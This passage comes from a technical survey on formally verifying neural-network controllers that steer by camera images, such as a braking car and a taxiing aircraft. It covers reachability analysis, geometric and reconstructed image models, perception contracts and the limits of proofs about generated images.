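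$$\bar R_F \cap \bar B = \varnothing,$$

then every run from the cell is safe, and the verifier doesn't need to carry the forward set any further.

Running a neural network in reverse is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) avoid this by treating the earlier state as an unknown. They search a given region for the smallest and largest value of each state variable that could lead into the target set in one step. These values define a box containing all possible predecessors.

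The first such box is often very loose, because the bounds on the controller must hold for the whole region. The method therefore uses the box as the new region, computes new bounds on the controller, and repeats this until the box stops shrinking much. The braking car can collide within one step only if $d \le 0.05\,v$, which at speeds of up to 30 m/s means it must be within 1.5 m of the obstacle. On the next pass, the verifier would only need to bound the braking commands for distances up to 1.5 m instead of 60 m. On a model of an aircraft's attitude control, this kind of refinement made the predecessor set about 200 times smaller.

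When the environment varies, a proof must distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. If a car starting from some state hits the obstacle only when the sun is low, that state may lead to a failure, so a safety proof has to include it in $\bar B$. A proof that a vehicle reaches a goal needs a backward set containing only states that reach the goal under every condition, so any approximation must make the set smaller. The forward set then has to lie entirely inside this backward set.

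Backward analysis speeds up verification only on some systems. The FABRIC study tested three systems whose controllers receive the state directly, and proved both safety and arrival at a goal. On a model of a car steering in a plane, replacing the last three of 50 forward steps with backward ones made the proof of each property 4 to 8 times faster. Because the two proofs need separate backward runs, the overall speedup was between 2 and 4 times. The combined method took about 8 times as long as forward analysis alone on an easy system, an actuated cart, and about twice as long on attitude control.

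### Which analysis settled which cells

For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues compute the forward set up to an intermediate step and then use backward analysis to show that it can't reach the obstacle. This was the most productive part of the procedure. Together, the analyses settled every cell of the grey system and more than 80% of the colour system.

| Analysis | Grey images | Colour images |
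|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 falsified | 3,498 falsified |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 verified | 305 verified |
| Slope adjustment and refinement | 551 verified | 156 verified |
| Unrolling (symbolic analysis) | 3 verified | 0 verified |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 verified | 4,216 verified |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis proved 58% of the verified cells in the grey system and 90% in the colour system. It probably has an advantage in these systems because all the failures happen at the obstacle. The backward sets therefore start in a small region, where the images should vary less.

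Forward analysis alone proved far fewer cells in the colour system than in the grey one, even though the colour system's image model is much smaller. One likely reason is that the colour model covers every altitude of the sun, while the grey generator's latent variables barely vary. The two systems also have different perception heads and different numbers of pixel values, so we can't tell from the table how much each change contributed.

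The team had searched 1,822 of the colour system's 1,825 unresolved cells for failures but had not yet analysed them further. The other three had gone through the procedure without a result.

### What the proofs cost

The grey system took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on a single H100. The first 80% of the cells took 160 hours, and the last 20% (2,000 cells) took the other 880, or about 26 minutes per cell. A run that has resolved 80% of its cells can therefore still have most of its computing time ahead.

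Verifying the colour system had taken 550 GPU-hours at 82% completion. Akinwande and colleagues expect a complete result to take about 3,600 hours if the computing time follows the same pattern.

They compare their grey result with the three-step result of Cai and colleagues. The new procedure verified the same 2,669 cells in under 10 GPU-hours and spent about 1,030 GPU-hours on the cells that the older method had left unresolved. They give the older method's time as 374 GPU-hours, but Cai and colleagues reported that time for a 10 Hz controller, while the cell counts beside it are for 20 Hz. The 374 GPU-hours are also only a rough equivalent for mixed hardware.

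The amount of computation at 20 Hz may well have been similar, since their method bounds the successors of each grid cell only once at either rate. Still, dividing 374 by 10 would not give a reliable estimate of the speedup. The number of resolved cells is much better evidence of progress, because both groups used the same generator, controller and grid.

According to its abstract, the newer paper is also the first to report verification results for colour images. That is true only at 20 Hz, because Cai and colleagues had already verified an attention network that used colour images at 10 Hz. The newer result covers a faster control rate and a physically defined range of lighting, but uses a simpler perception head.

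### Why did unrolling settle only three cells?

One plausible reason, given earlier, is that this procedure has no grid rounding for unrolling to correct.

The table also understates how many cells unrolling can help prove, because it credits each cell to only one analysis. Backward analysis is credited with all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved by unrolling three steps.

Unrolling may also have had little time to prove these cells. The settings allow it 3,600 seconds, presumably per cell, but if the whole procedure took less than 10 hours for 2,669 cells, it averaged less than 14 seconds per cell. The count of three is therefore a poor measure of how many cells unrolling could settle if the verifier relied on it.

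In *Closing the Loop*, unrolling preserves the links between steps, but the linear bounds on each nonlinear operation still depend on boxes from an earlier forward pass. If the image-based version works the same way, wide boxes would make the bounds inside the image model and controller loose at every step, and preserving the links would not tighten them. Unrolling would then help least in the harder cells, where forward analysis has already done badly. Running the procedure without its backward stage would show how much unrolling helps by itself.

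### The cost of attention in the perception head

The colour result uses a convolutional perception head instead of the original system's head with attention layers because it is faster to verify. In the earlier comparison of three heads, each verified cell took about 5 minutes with the convolutional head, 11 with an attention head of similar size, and 58 with the original attention head.

Akinwande and colleagues started each test on the same block of 100 cells, with distances from 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. A car at 11.7 m/s needs almost 9 m to stop at full braking, so parts of this block leave little room for error and are probably harder than average. If every safe cell took 58 minutes, verifying 6,500 of them would take about 6,300 GPU-hours. Replacing the head avoids this computation but reduces accuracy.

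An attention layer divides an image into parts and gives each pair of parts a score. It then computes each part's output as a weighted average of values from all the parts. A function called softmax turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

The weights always add to 1, but a verifier that bounds each one separately doesn't use this constraint. If two scores can each range from −1 to 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, but separate bounds on the weights give a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

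In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solve this part of the problem exactly. For fixed values and separate ranges of scores, the smallest weighted average always occurs when each score is at one end of its range. With $K$ scores, sorting the values reduces the number of combinations to check from $2^K$ to $K + 1$. On a small classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this method raised the share of certified images from 20% to 78% at one level of pixel noise. They also prove that no method can get tighter bounds from the separate score ranges alone, so further improvement would require tracking how the scores vary together.

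The scores are also hard to bound, because each is a sum of products of two numbers that both depend on the image. For $q$ and $k$ between −1 and 1, the McCormick relaxation gives the lower bounds $-q-k-1$ and $q+k-1$ on $qk$. The first is exact at $q = k = -1$ but too low by 4 at $q = k = 1$, and the second is exact at $q = k = 1$ but too low by 4 at $q = k = -1$. A verifier that always uses the same one can therefore get very loose bounds on the scores.

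Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine such bounds. The larger of the two can be written as

$$-q-k-1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2q+2k),$$

which is exact at both corners. It isn't linear, but the verifier can replace the ReLU with a line of adjustable slope, as it would for an ordinary neuron. A slope of 0 or 1 gives back one of the original bounds, while a slope of 1/2 gives the constant −1, which is too low by 2 at both corners. The verifier can then choose whichever slope gives the tightest final result. On networks that classify the sentiment of sentences, Liu and colleagues obtained tighter results for most of their 1,400 test problems.

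Both papers study small changes to a single input, so neither shows how much these bounds would help over hundreds of control steps. Splitting the problem is also less effective for attention than for ReLUs. Splitting an unstable ReLU's input range at zero makes the function linear on each side, which removes its approximation error. The products and softmax functions in attention have no such point, so each split only reduces their error.

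## Can the proof do without a learned image generator?

All the image models so far learned from examples what the camera sees, so any errors in what they learned carry over into a proof based on them. A verifier can avoid this in two ways. It can calculate the image from the rules of perspective and a description of the scene, or it can leave images out of the control proof, assume a limit on the perception head's errors, and check that limit separately.

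### From positions to pixels

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. If a point in the scene lies $X$ metres to the right of the camera's axis, $Y$ metres below it and $Z$ metres ahead, it appears in the image at column $u$ and row $v$:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + \frac{w}{2}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + \frac{h}{2}.$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height and $f$ is the focal length, all in pixels. The vehicle's state determines where the camera is and which way it points, and therefore $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ for every point of a known scene. The colour of a pixel then depends on which surface covers it.

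For a camera with $w = 640$ and $f = 533$, the left edge of a white area appears at column 373 when it is 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead. If the vehicle may be anywhere within a cell 0.17 m wide, so that $X$ lies between 2.00 and 2.17 m, the edge lies between columns 373 and 378. Every pixel to the left of those columns is certainly tarmac, every pixel to the right is certainly white, and the few in between could be either. A verifier can give those few the range from 0 to 1, or bound each of them by linear functions of the vehicle's position. This requires no training images and no choice of range for a latent variable.

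Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built a model of this kind in *NNLander-VeriF* for an aircraft approaching a runway, with the runway reduced to two straight lines. They wanted a camera model made of ReLUs so that existing verifiers could handle it, but no ReLU network can divide by $Z$ exactly. They therefore moved the division into the equations of motion by describing the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image. In these coordinates, testing whether the line crosses the edge of a pixel takes only weighted sums and comparisons of signs, and ReLUs can do both.

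The weights follow from the camera and the runway, so nothing has to be trained. But the model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for both lines in the experiment's 16×16 black-and-white images. At 640×480, it would need 42 million. Checking the controller took 76 seconds on average for each region of states, or more than three and a half days for all 4,096 regions. The property was also modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one set of states for 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

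In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues started from three-dimensional scenes and divided the space of camera positions into regions within which the image does not change, so the controller has to be run only once per region. At higher resolution, smaller camera movements change the image, so the regions become smaller and more numerous. In a later paper, the group instead gave each pixel an interval containing its values from all camera positions in a larger region.

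### Scenes made of moving parts

Many simple scenes consist of a few flat shapes that each move in their own way. Estornell and colleagues use this structure to verify controllers for three standard simulated tasks: a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum, and Acrobot, a two-link arm. They give each moving part a picture and a mask, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The state determines how far to turn and shift each picture and its mask. For Acrobot, the first link turns by its joint angle, and the second link turns by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first.

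The parts then have to go back into one image. With a background $Y_0$ and two parts, of which the second is in front, each pixel has the value

$$Y = (1-\alpha_2)\big[(1-\alpha_1)\,Y_0 + \alpha_1 Y_1\big] + \alpha_2 Y_2,$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the colours of the parts at that pixel and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their masks. Suppose the background is white (1) and a dark link (0.2) covers half the pixel. If nothing else is there, the pixel has the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

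For a range of states, the method works in three stages:

1. A tool called DeepG finds linear bounds on each colour and mask value as functions of the angles and shifts. It fits the lines to sampled values and then moves them outward by at least the largest violation that could remain between samples, which makes them sound.
2. CROWN, the backward form of linear relaxation, bounds the products in the blending formula and then the controller.
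3. The dynamics turn the range of states and the range of commands into a box of possible next states, and the process starts again.

Applying CROWN directly to the rotations would have been simpler, but Estornell and colleagues say it can need too much memory and give useless bounds. The third stage also loses the link between state and command, as the early grid methods did.

The largest images have 100×100 colour pixels, or 30,000 numbers, about three times as many as in any closed-loop system described so far. The table shows how many seconds it took to bound the image at one time step.

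| Image size | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25×25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50×50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100×100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The largest images have a hundred times as many pixels as the smallest and take 7 to 36 times as long. This is encouraging, but the times don't include the controller.

The study also comes closest to the missing experiment on image size. Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets for the same three tasks at 25×25, 50×50 and 100×100, and larger images tended to give looser sets, most clearly for Acrobot. But each image size needed its own controller, and the team points out that the controllers trained on larger images may behave more erratically. Training one controller on small images and feeding it large images averaged down to that size would have separated this explanation from the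 effect of image size itself.

The sets stay useful for several time steps, but the team doesn't report a proof that any of the three systems is safe over a full run. The method also needs a scene that someone can divide into parts by hand, which is easy for a simulated pendulum but hard for a street.

### Markings of known shape

Road signs and runway markings have standard shapes and published dimensions, so they suit a geometric model. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (January 2026, since revised) extends the landing work from two lines to any flat marking made of polygons. The camera can now have any pose, meaning its position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe.

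The model projects each polygon's corners into the image and checks each pixel against every edge. A pixel is inside the polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge. The model then combines the polygons, for instance by cutting a letter out of a sign. At 640×480 pixels, a slow-vehicle sign with 9 corners needs about 6 million ReLUs, and a set of runway markings with 76 corners needs 47 million.

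No current verifier could pass sets through networks of that size, and the team doesn't try. They use the model to draw the marking from a grid of poses 50 mm and 5° apart, 1.58 million of them for the sign, and run a trained pose estimator on each image. A bound on the error between grid points then follows from how fast the image and the estimate can change:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \epsilon + \eta + L_1 L_2\,\eta.$$

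Here $\epsilon$ is the worst error on the grid, $\eta$ is the grid spacing, $L_1$ limits how much the image changes per unit of movement, and $L_2$ limits how much the estimate changes per unit of change in the image. (The full formula has another term for different poses that produce the same image, but the team found no such poses on the grid.) For the sign's position, this gives 375 + 50 + 8 = 434 mm.

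This approach scales well to large images. Drawing the sign takes 3.5 ms at both 120×100 and 640×480, so the whole grid takes about an hour and a half. The error bounds are wide, however. The bound is 434 mm for the sign, with the camera only 350 to 1,500 mm away, and 2,033 mm for a scaled-down copy of the runway markings, viewed from 1.2 to 4 m. Typical errors are much smaller, with medians of 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the markings.

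The proof also has a gap. It requires a finite $L_1$, but each pixel is either black or white, so two arbitrarily close poses can produce images that differ by a whole pixel, which no finite $L_1$ allows. The team sets $L_1 = 1$, which is too small even for larger movements. If the camera is 1 m from the sign and moves 50 mm sideways, the outline shifts by about 27 pixels and roughly 10,000 pixels flip. The distance between the two images is then about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, but $L_1 = 1$ allows only 50.

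For this movement, the correction would raise the last term from 8 to about 17 mm, which hardly matters beside 375 mm. A sound version of the bound might therefore not be much worse, but someone would have to derive it from a limit on how many pixels can flip. The published tests don't show whether the bound holds between grid points, because their synthetic test poses all come from the same grid.

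The result covers single images, without a controller or a closed loop. But it gives a guaranteed limit on the estimation error, which the contract methods described below require.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Polygons cannot describe a garden or an airport in any detail. Newer scene models can, because software fits them to photographs. A Gaussian splat scene consists of many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs in space, often hundreds of thousands. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that returns the colour and opacity at any point in space. In both cases, a pixel's colour is a sum over the blobs or sample points along its line of sight:

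$$\text{colour} = \sum_i c_i\,a_i \prod_{j \text{ in front of } i} (1 - a_j),$$

where $c_i$ is the colour and $a_i$ the opacity of item $i$. Each item contributes its colour, dimmed by everything in front of it.

*Abstract Rendering*, in a first version from March 2025, computes sound bounds on these colours when the camera may be anywhere in a range of poses. It uses CROWN for most of the computation, but the formula causes two problems. One is that blobs can change places in depth when the camera moves, so a verifier that sorts them first may have to allow several to be frontmost at once. If these are red, green and blue, the upper bound on the pixel is white. The method therefore skips the sorting and checks separately for each pair whether one blob hides the other.

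The second problem is that the same opacity appears in many terms of the sum. The conference version of *Abstract Rendering*, from later in 2025, rewrites the sum for NeRFs so that it works from back to front and uses each opacity only once per step:

$$\text{colour so far} \;\leftarrow\; a_i c_i + (1 - a_i)\cdot\text{colour so far}.$$

In an example with five points whose opacities are each uncertain by 0.1, the original formula gives a range from 0.780 to 1.029. The rewritten formula gives 0.826 to 0.926, and random sampling finds values from 0.831 to 0.922. The rewritten formula needs a fixed order from front to back, so it doesn't work for blobs whose order changes.

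On whole images the bounds are much looser. The distance between a pixel's upper and lower bounds can be at most 1.73, the distance from black to white in three colour channels. When the camera at a simulated airport could turn by a thousandth of a radian, the average distance was 0.40, compared with 0.02 in sampled images. Cutting the range of poses into pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computing time. A single piece took 20 minutes for these 160×160 images, which is very slow for a closed loop with thousands of cells and hundreds of steps.

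The conference version also connects the bounds to image networks. In one test, a camera circles an aeroplane at 40 m, and a classifier has to recognise it from every angle. The team cut the circle into 62,832 intervals and certified 74.5% of them in 19 hours. Sampling suggests the classifier is right on 96.0%. Each interval covers only 4 mm of the camera's path, whereas a cell in the braking grid is 600 mm long.

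Another test checks whether a network estimates the camera's position to within 20%. The method certified 23% of intervals for an aeroplane made of blobs, where sampling found 52% correct, and 70% for a truck in a NeRF, where sampling found 75%. All of these results concern single images, and the team leaves controllers that steer by camera to future work.

### Verifying perception and control separately

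The braking car's controller uses the image only to estimate the distance, so a verifier can split the proof at that estimate. For each state $x$, choose a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates, for instance all distances within 1 m of the true one. Also choose a region $R$ that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The proof then has two parts:

- **Perception:** for every state $x$ in $R$ and every allowed environment, the estimate lies in $M(x)$.
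- **Control:** for every state $x$ in $R$ and every estimate in $M(x)$, the next state lies in $R$.

If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe for an unlimited number of steps. It starts in $R$, which contains no failures. Whenever it is in $R$, the perception condition guarantees that the estimate is in $M(x)$, and the control condition then guarantees that the next state is also in $R$, so the vehicle never leaves $R$. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the control proof assumes that the estimate is in $M(x)$ and the perception system has to guarantee it. The set-valued function $M$ is a perception contract.

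The control condition doesn't involve images, so its difficulty doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The perception condition has to hold only inside $R$, so errors in the network's distance estimates beyond the edge of the runway do no harm if the aircraft never gets there.

The sets $M(x)$ must be small enough, however. Take the taxiing aircraft, which steers by $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$, and suppose the contract allows errors of up to $a$ metres in position and $b$ degrees in heading. One thing the network may then do is make the largest error in the same direction every time. The aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero and its nose points straight along the runway:

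$$0.74\,(p + a) + 0.44\,b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = -a - 0.59\,b.$$

With errors of 1 m and 2°, the aircraft ends up 2.2 m from the centreline. With 6 m and 7°, it ends up more than 10 m away and off the runway, so no choice of $R$ can work. This is true even if the real network makes a 6 m error only occasionally and corrects it on the next image, because this kind of contract bounds the size of the errors but doesn't describe how they follow one another.

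The shape of $M(x)$ also matters. Under a contract such as "within 1 m of the true position", $M(x)$ moves with the state, which keeps the link between state and command. Using a single range for a whole cell would lose that link. Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, use sets whose centres are piecewise linear functions of the true values.

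They also build the contract in an unusual order. They first fit the centre of $M(x)$ to data from the perception system, then use the control program to choose the set's size and shape so that the loop is safe. A tool that checks C programs can confirm that safety on the actual control code. The safety proof therefore succeeds by design, and the open question is how well the real network fits the contract. They measure this last, by checking how often the network's estimates fall inside the sets.

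### Contracts that rest on tests

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues developed perception contracts further in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) credits this line of work with constructing contracts automatically from data and verifying several lane-keeping systems. But the guarantee is weaker here, because data can only show that the estimates fell inside $M(x)$ in the cases tested. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), one of the newest papers in the series, states that researchers check this condition empirically because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are so complex.

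The proof therefore shows only that the car stays in its lane if the network satisfies the contract. I don't think this is a weak result, since engineers then know exactly what to test for. But the objection to simulation applies again, because a shadow that nobody included in the tests can make the network violate the contract while the proof remains valid.

The method handles far more complex systems than the others. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies it to an aircraft landing on a runway, with 6 state variables, and a drone flying through a series of gates, with 12. For the drone, a grid with only ten divisions per variable would have a trillion cells. The method refines the contract using both the data and the safety requirement, and it gives the conditions under which the contract holds. It can also find conditions that may break the requirement, such as a sun low on the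 horizon.

The vehicle can't use an ordinary contract while driving, because the contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. An inverse perception contract starts from the estimate instead and gives its possible errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* builds on the same idea. Its controller computes which states the vehicle could be in and acts as if it were in the riskiest one. This can make up for a mediocre perception system, though it presumably makes the driving more cautious.

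Other recent work improves the control half of the argument. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes that the estimation error takes its worst allowed value at every moment. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs the planned path and the controller together, so that the vehicle can pass through places where its perception is more accurate. In a test with a small model car, it was safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method. The car used 64 laser range readings and no camera, and the guarantee again requires a valid bound on the perception error.

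### Replacing the network with a table of errors

A contract treats rare and frequent errors alike. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) account for how often each error happens. They study a network that guides aircraft on taxiways. They replace the camera and the network with confusion matrices, which are tables of how often the network gives each answer for each true position. The loop becomes a chain of random transitions between a finite number of states, and a standard tool can compute the probability of a failure. They also add run-time guards, which check the network's behaviour on the current image, and show how these make the system safer.

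The table has the same size for any camera, but it can be misleading over several steps because errors on successive images may not be independent. Suppose, hypothetically, that the network mistakes left for right on 10% of images and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five such mistakes in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of a given run of five would be 1 in 100,000. But if a shadow causes them, the second image will probably look much like the first, and the true probability could be close to 1 in 10. The shadow that caused the Boeing network's errors lasted far longer than one image.

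The table also comes from a limited set of images, so its entries are uncertain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) gives each transition a range of probabilities to allow for this.

### Which scenes, which guarantee, how many pixels

The approaches prove such different things that ranking them would mean little. The table compares what each has handled so far.

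| Approach | Scenes | Largest images | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generators | any with enough training images | 96×96 grey | the closed loop, for generated images |
| Separately moving parts | flat shapes in simple simulations | 100×100 colour | several steps of the loop, for every image the simulation can draw |
| Markings of known shape | one flat marking, black and white | 640×480 | errors on single images, with the gap described above |
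| Reconstructed scenes | static scenes, from photographs | 200×200 colour | single images of the reconstruction |
| Perception contracts | any where the perception system can be tested | no limit | the control half only |

Where a geometric model applies, it gives a better guarantee than a learned generator. The world models in earlier sections would have trouble with a shadow that moves across the tarmac. In a geometric model the shadow is a polygon, and the sun's position determines exactly where it falls. But someone has to think of including it. A learned generator learns skid marks and patches of new tarmac from its training images without anyone listing them, while a geometric model of a clean runway leaves them out.

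Replacing the learned generator with geometry removes only part of the difficulty of handling many pixels. The controller still has to process the whole image, which loosens the bounds, and bounds on a rendered scene can be slower to compute than bounds on a small learned decoder. Contracts remove the pixels from the control proof, and testing the perception system takes only one run of the network per image, but proving the perception condition requires an image model again.

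A combination looks promising to me, though no one appears to have tried it. In a fixed scene, the braking car's camera view depends only on the distance, so a verifier could use a reconstructed road to compute a proved set $M(d)$ for each short interval of distance, then verify the control half without any images. At the aeroplane test's interval length of 4 mm and speed of about one second per interval, 60 m of road would take 15,000 intervals and under five hours, compared with 1,043 hours for the complete grey-image proof. This estimate is crude, since a quarter of the aeroplane intervals remained uncertified and a single interval with useless bounds near the obstacle could make the proof fail.

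## What does a proof about generated images say about the real camera?

A proof that uses an image model covers only the images that the model can produce, so by itself it guarantees nothing about a vehicle with a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, and the other learned image models described so far also lack one. In most of these studies the camera being modelled is itself simulated, so there is a second gap between the simulated images and those from a real camera mounted on a wing or windscreen.

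### What it would take to close the gap

There is a conditional result. Ma and Wu assume that for every state $x$ and every environment $e$, the image model $\hat P$ can produce an image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the camera's image:

$$\sup_{x,\,e}\; \inf_{z}\; \lVert P(x, e) - \hat P(x, z) \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

If this holds, a verifier can account for the camera by including, at each step, every image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. Suppose the computed set at step $k$ contains the vehicle's true state. The camera's image from that state is within $\epsilon$ of a generated image for the same state, so the verifier has included both that image and the resulting command. The next computed set therefore contains the true next state.

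So a proved value of $\epsilon$ is missing. Testing can't provide one, because $\epsilon$ has to hold for the worst picture in any condition the vehicle might meet.

Even a proved $\epsilon$ would help only if it were small. In the attack on the taxiing controller described earlier, Julian and colleagues changed each of the 128 pixels by at most 0.028, so the altered image was at most $0.028\sqrt{128} \approx 0.32$ from the original. A verifier that allowed every image within 0.32 of a generated one would have to allow such disturbances at every step, and would probably fail to prove the aircraft safe. The typical pixel errors that Akinwande and colleagues measured for taxiing image models correspond to distances of 0.36 to 0.47, about as large as the disturbances that made this controller fail. However, they fixed the latent variables at the centre of their range, so the nearest image each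 model can produce may be a good deal closer.

### The recall metric

Katz and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest generated image directly. For each camera image $o_i$, taken at state $x_i$, they computed

$$r_i = \min_{z}\; \lVert \hat P(x_i, z) - o_i \rVert_2,$$

using the same kind of optimiser that bounds the steering angle. The recall at a chosen distance $r$ is the fraction of images with $r_i \le r$. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by 0.088 each.

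The metric is good at exposing mode collapse. One of the two small generators, trained adversarially, seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the centreline's dashes, and its distances were clearly larger than those of the distilled generator used in the proof. The distilled generator's worst reproduction had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the collapsed generator's worst was missing large parts of a dash.

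The metric is weaker evidence about the real camera. Katz and colleagues computed it on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator reproduces new ones. Those images all come from one 200 m stretch of runway. The theorem has no time limit, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s crosses that stretch in 40 seconds, and its camera then records tarmac that isn't in the data.

The controller can also fail even when recall is high. Suppose 99% of camera images are close enough to a generated image for the proof to cover them. The controller uses one image per second, or 16 in a 16-second run. If the misses were independent, about 15% of such runs would include at least one image that the proof doesn't cover. These are likely to be unusual images, which are also the most likely to cause controller errors.

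Katz and colleagues made two further checks that bear more directly on safety. The controller made similar errors in estimating position and heading from camera images and generated ones, and simulated runs from nine starting positions followed similar paths with either kind of image. These results are encouraging, but like all tests, they can't rule out failures in untested cases.

### How much variation does a proof cover?

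The proof covers only images generated from the range of latent values given to the verifier, even if the generator can produce others.

For the taxiing aircraft, the two latent variables were sampled uniformly from −1 to 1 in training, but the proof covered only values from −0.8 to 0.8, which is $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the original square. Katz and colleagues report that this restriction did not significantly worsen the recall metric, so the discarded 36% seems to have added few realistic images.

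The braking system is a very different case. According to the network tables of Cai and colleagues, its generators take four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values within ±0.01. A standard normal variable falls in that range with probability 0.00798. For all four to do so, the probability is

$$0.00798^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about four in a billion. A typical draw lies about 1.9 from the centre, while the farthest corner of the verified box is 0.02 away. To cover half of the distribution, a box would have to extend to about ±1.4 in each variable, 140 times as far.

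This figure of four billionths is a share of the generator's inputs, not of all road scenes. If the generator hardly responds to its latent variables, a narrow box excludes little variation, but the full range wouldn't represent much either. Either way, the proof covers close to one image for each distance, much like a proof with a deterministic model. Akinwande and colleagues set the grey generator's latent variables to zero, the centre of this box, when they compared its images with simulator images, so the typical pixel error of 0.19 they found also describes the images in the proof.

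Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges will require better scalability. Ladner and colleagues also describe the distances and latent variables of the related generators in the verification competition as constrained to small ranges. Solving the competition problems therefore doesn't show that a tool can handle the full variety of images the generators produce.

The colour braking model, by contrast, covers the whole range of sun altitudes in its training data.

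### New latent values at every step

The latent variables may take new values at every step, like the environment they replace. A cell verified in the colour system is therefore also safe under constant light, but a falsified cell may fail only if the sun's position changes abruptly between steps.

The real sun moves by at most 0.05° in 11.9 s, so a verifier could divide the 90° of possible altitudes into narrow bands and analyse each one separately, assuming the sun stays in that band for the whole run. Each analysis would cover far less variation, so its bounds should be tighter, but the verifier would have to run many more of them.

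Redrawing the latent values for each picture is partly realistic for the aircraft. The latent variables have to account for where the dashes fall, which changes between pictures because the aircraft moves 5 m. Holding the values fixed for a whole run would leave out most of the sequences the camera records.

Random simulation can miss failures if it picks a new sun altitude for every picture. Suppose a controller brakes too late whenever the sun is below 10°. On a real evening, the sun would be that low in all 238 pictures, but the chance of this happening in such a simulation is practically zero. Set-based analysis covers this case, whereas a simulation finds it only if the altitude stays fixed within each run, as it did when Akinwande and colleagues collected their training images.

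### Rounding errors

Akinwande and colleagues take several precautions against rounding errors in their bounds, but these don't prove that the bounds hold despite rounding. They use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and turn off a faster mode of the graphics processor that keeps only about three digits of each factor in a product. They use 64-bit numbers for the final comparisons, such as whether the lowest possible distance is above zero. They also record differences between 32-bit and 64-bit results to detect rounding problems.

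Rounding errors in the equations of motion are tiny. Between 32 and 64 m, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 mm apart, so rounding the car's distance once per step could shift it by less than half a millimetre over 238 steps. Errors inside the networks are harder to estimate because each bound combines thousands of products. A verifier could account for all these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the computation would be slower and the bounds slightly looser. The vehicle's computer also rounds, possibly differently, so a full proof would have to cover its errors too.

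Rounding is a minor concern for the braking car compared with a typical pixel error of 0.19. It matters most for cells that pass by a very small margin.

### Proofs for a random start and any environment

Ma and Wu combine a proof with a statistical estimate, in what they call semi-probabilistic verification. They draw $N$ starting states at random from the distribution expected in use. From each one, they compute the reachable sets over $K$ steps, allowing any latent values at every step, and count the number $V$ of starts for which these sets avoid all unsafe states. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of sample, the share of all starts that are safe is then at least

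$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

They use $N = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the second term about 0.03. If 1,900 of the starts pass, at least 92% of all starts are safe, with 95% confidence. If all 2,000 pass, the formula gives 97%, while an exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%, so the formula's bound is rather loose for a very safe controller.

The probability is only over starting states, and the guarantee covers even the worst environment within the generator's range. If 2,000 ordinary simulations succeeded, they would support a similar percentage, but only for starting states and environments drawn at random together. A grid proof covers every state in a verified cell, whereas this method allows a few per cent of starting states to be unsafe, and those could all be close together. The percentage no longer applies if the vehicle's real starting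 states follow a different distribution.

In return, the method doesn't need a grid of states. Each analysis begins from a single state, so at first only the latent variables make the image uncertain. The number of samples needed for a given margin also doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Ma and Wu's drone has seven state variables, three for position and four for orientation. Dividing each into ten intervals would make ten million cells, but 2,000 samples give the same 3% margin for the drone as for a car.

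### Training a controller that is easier to verify

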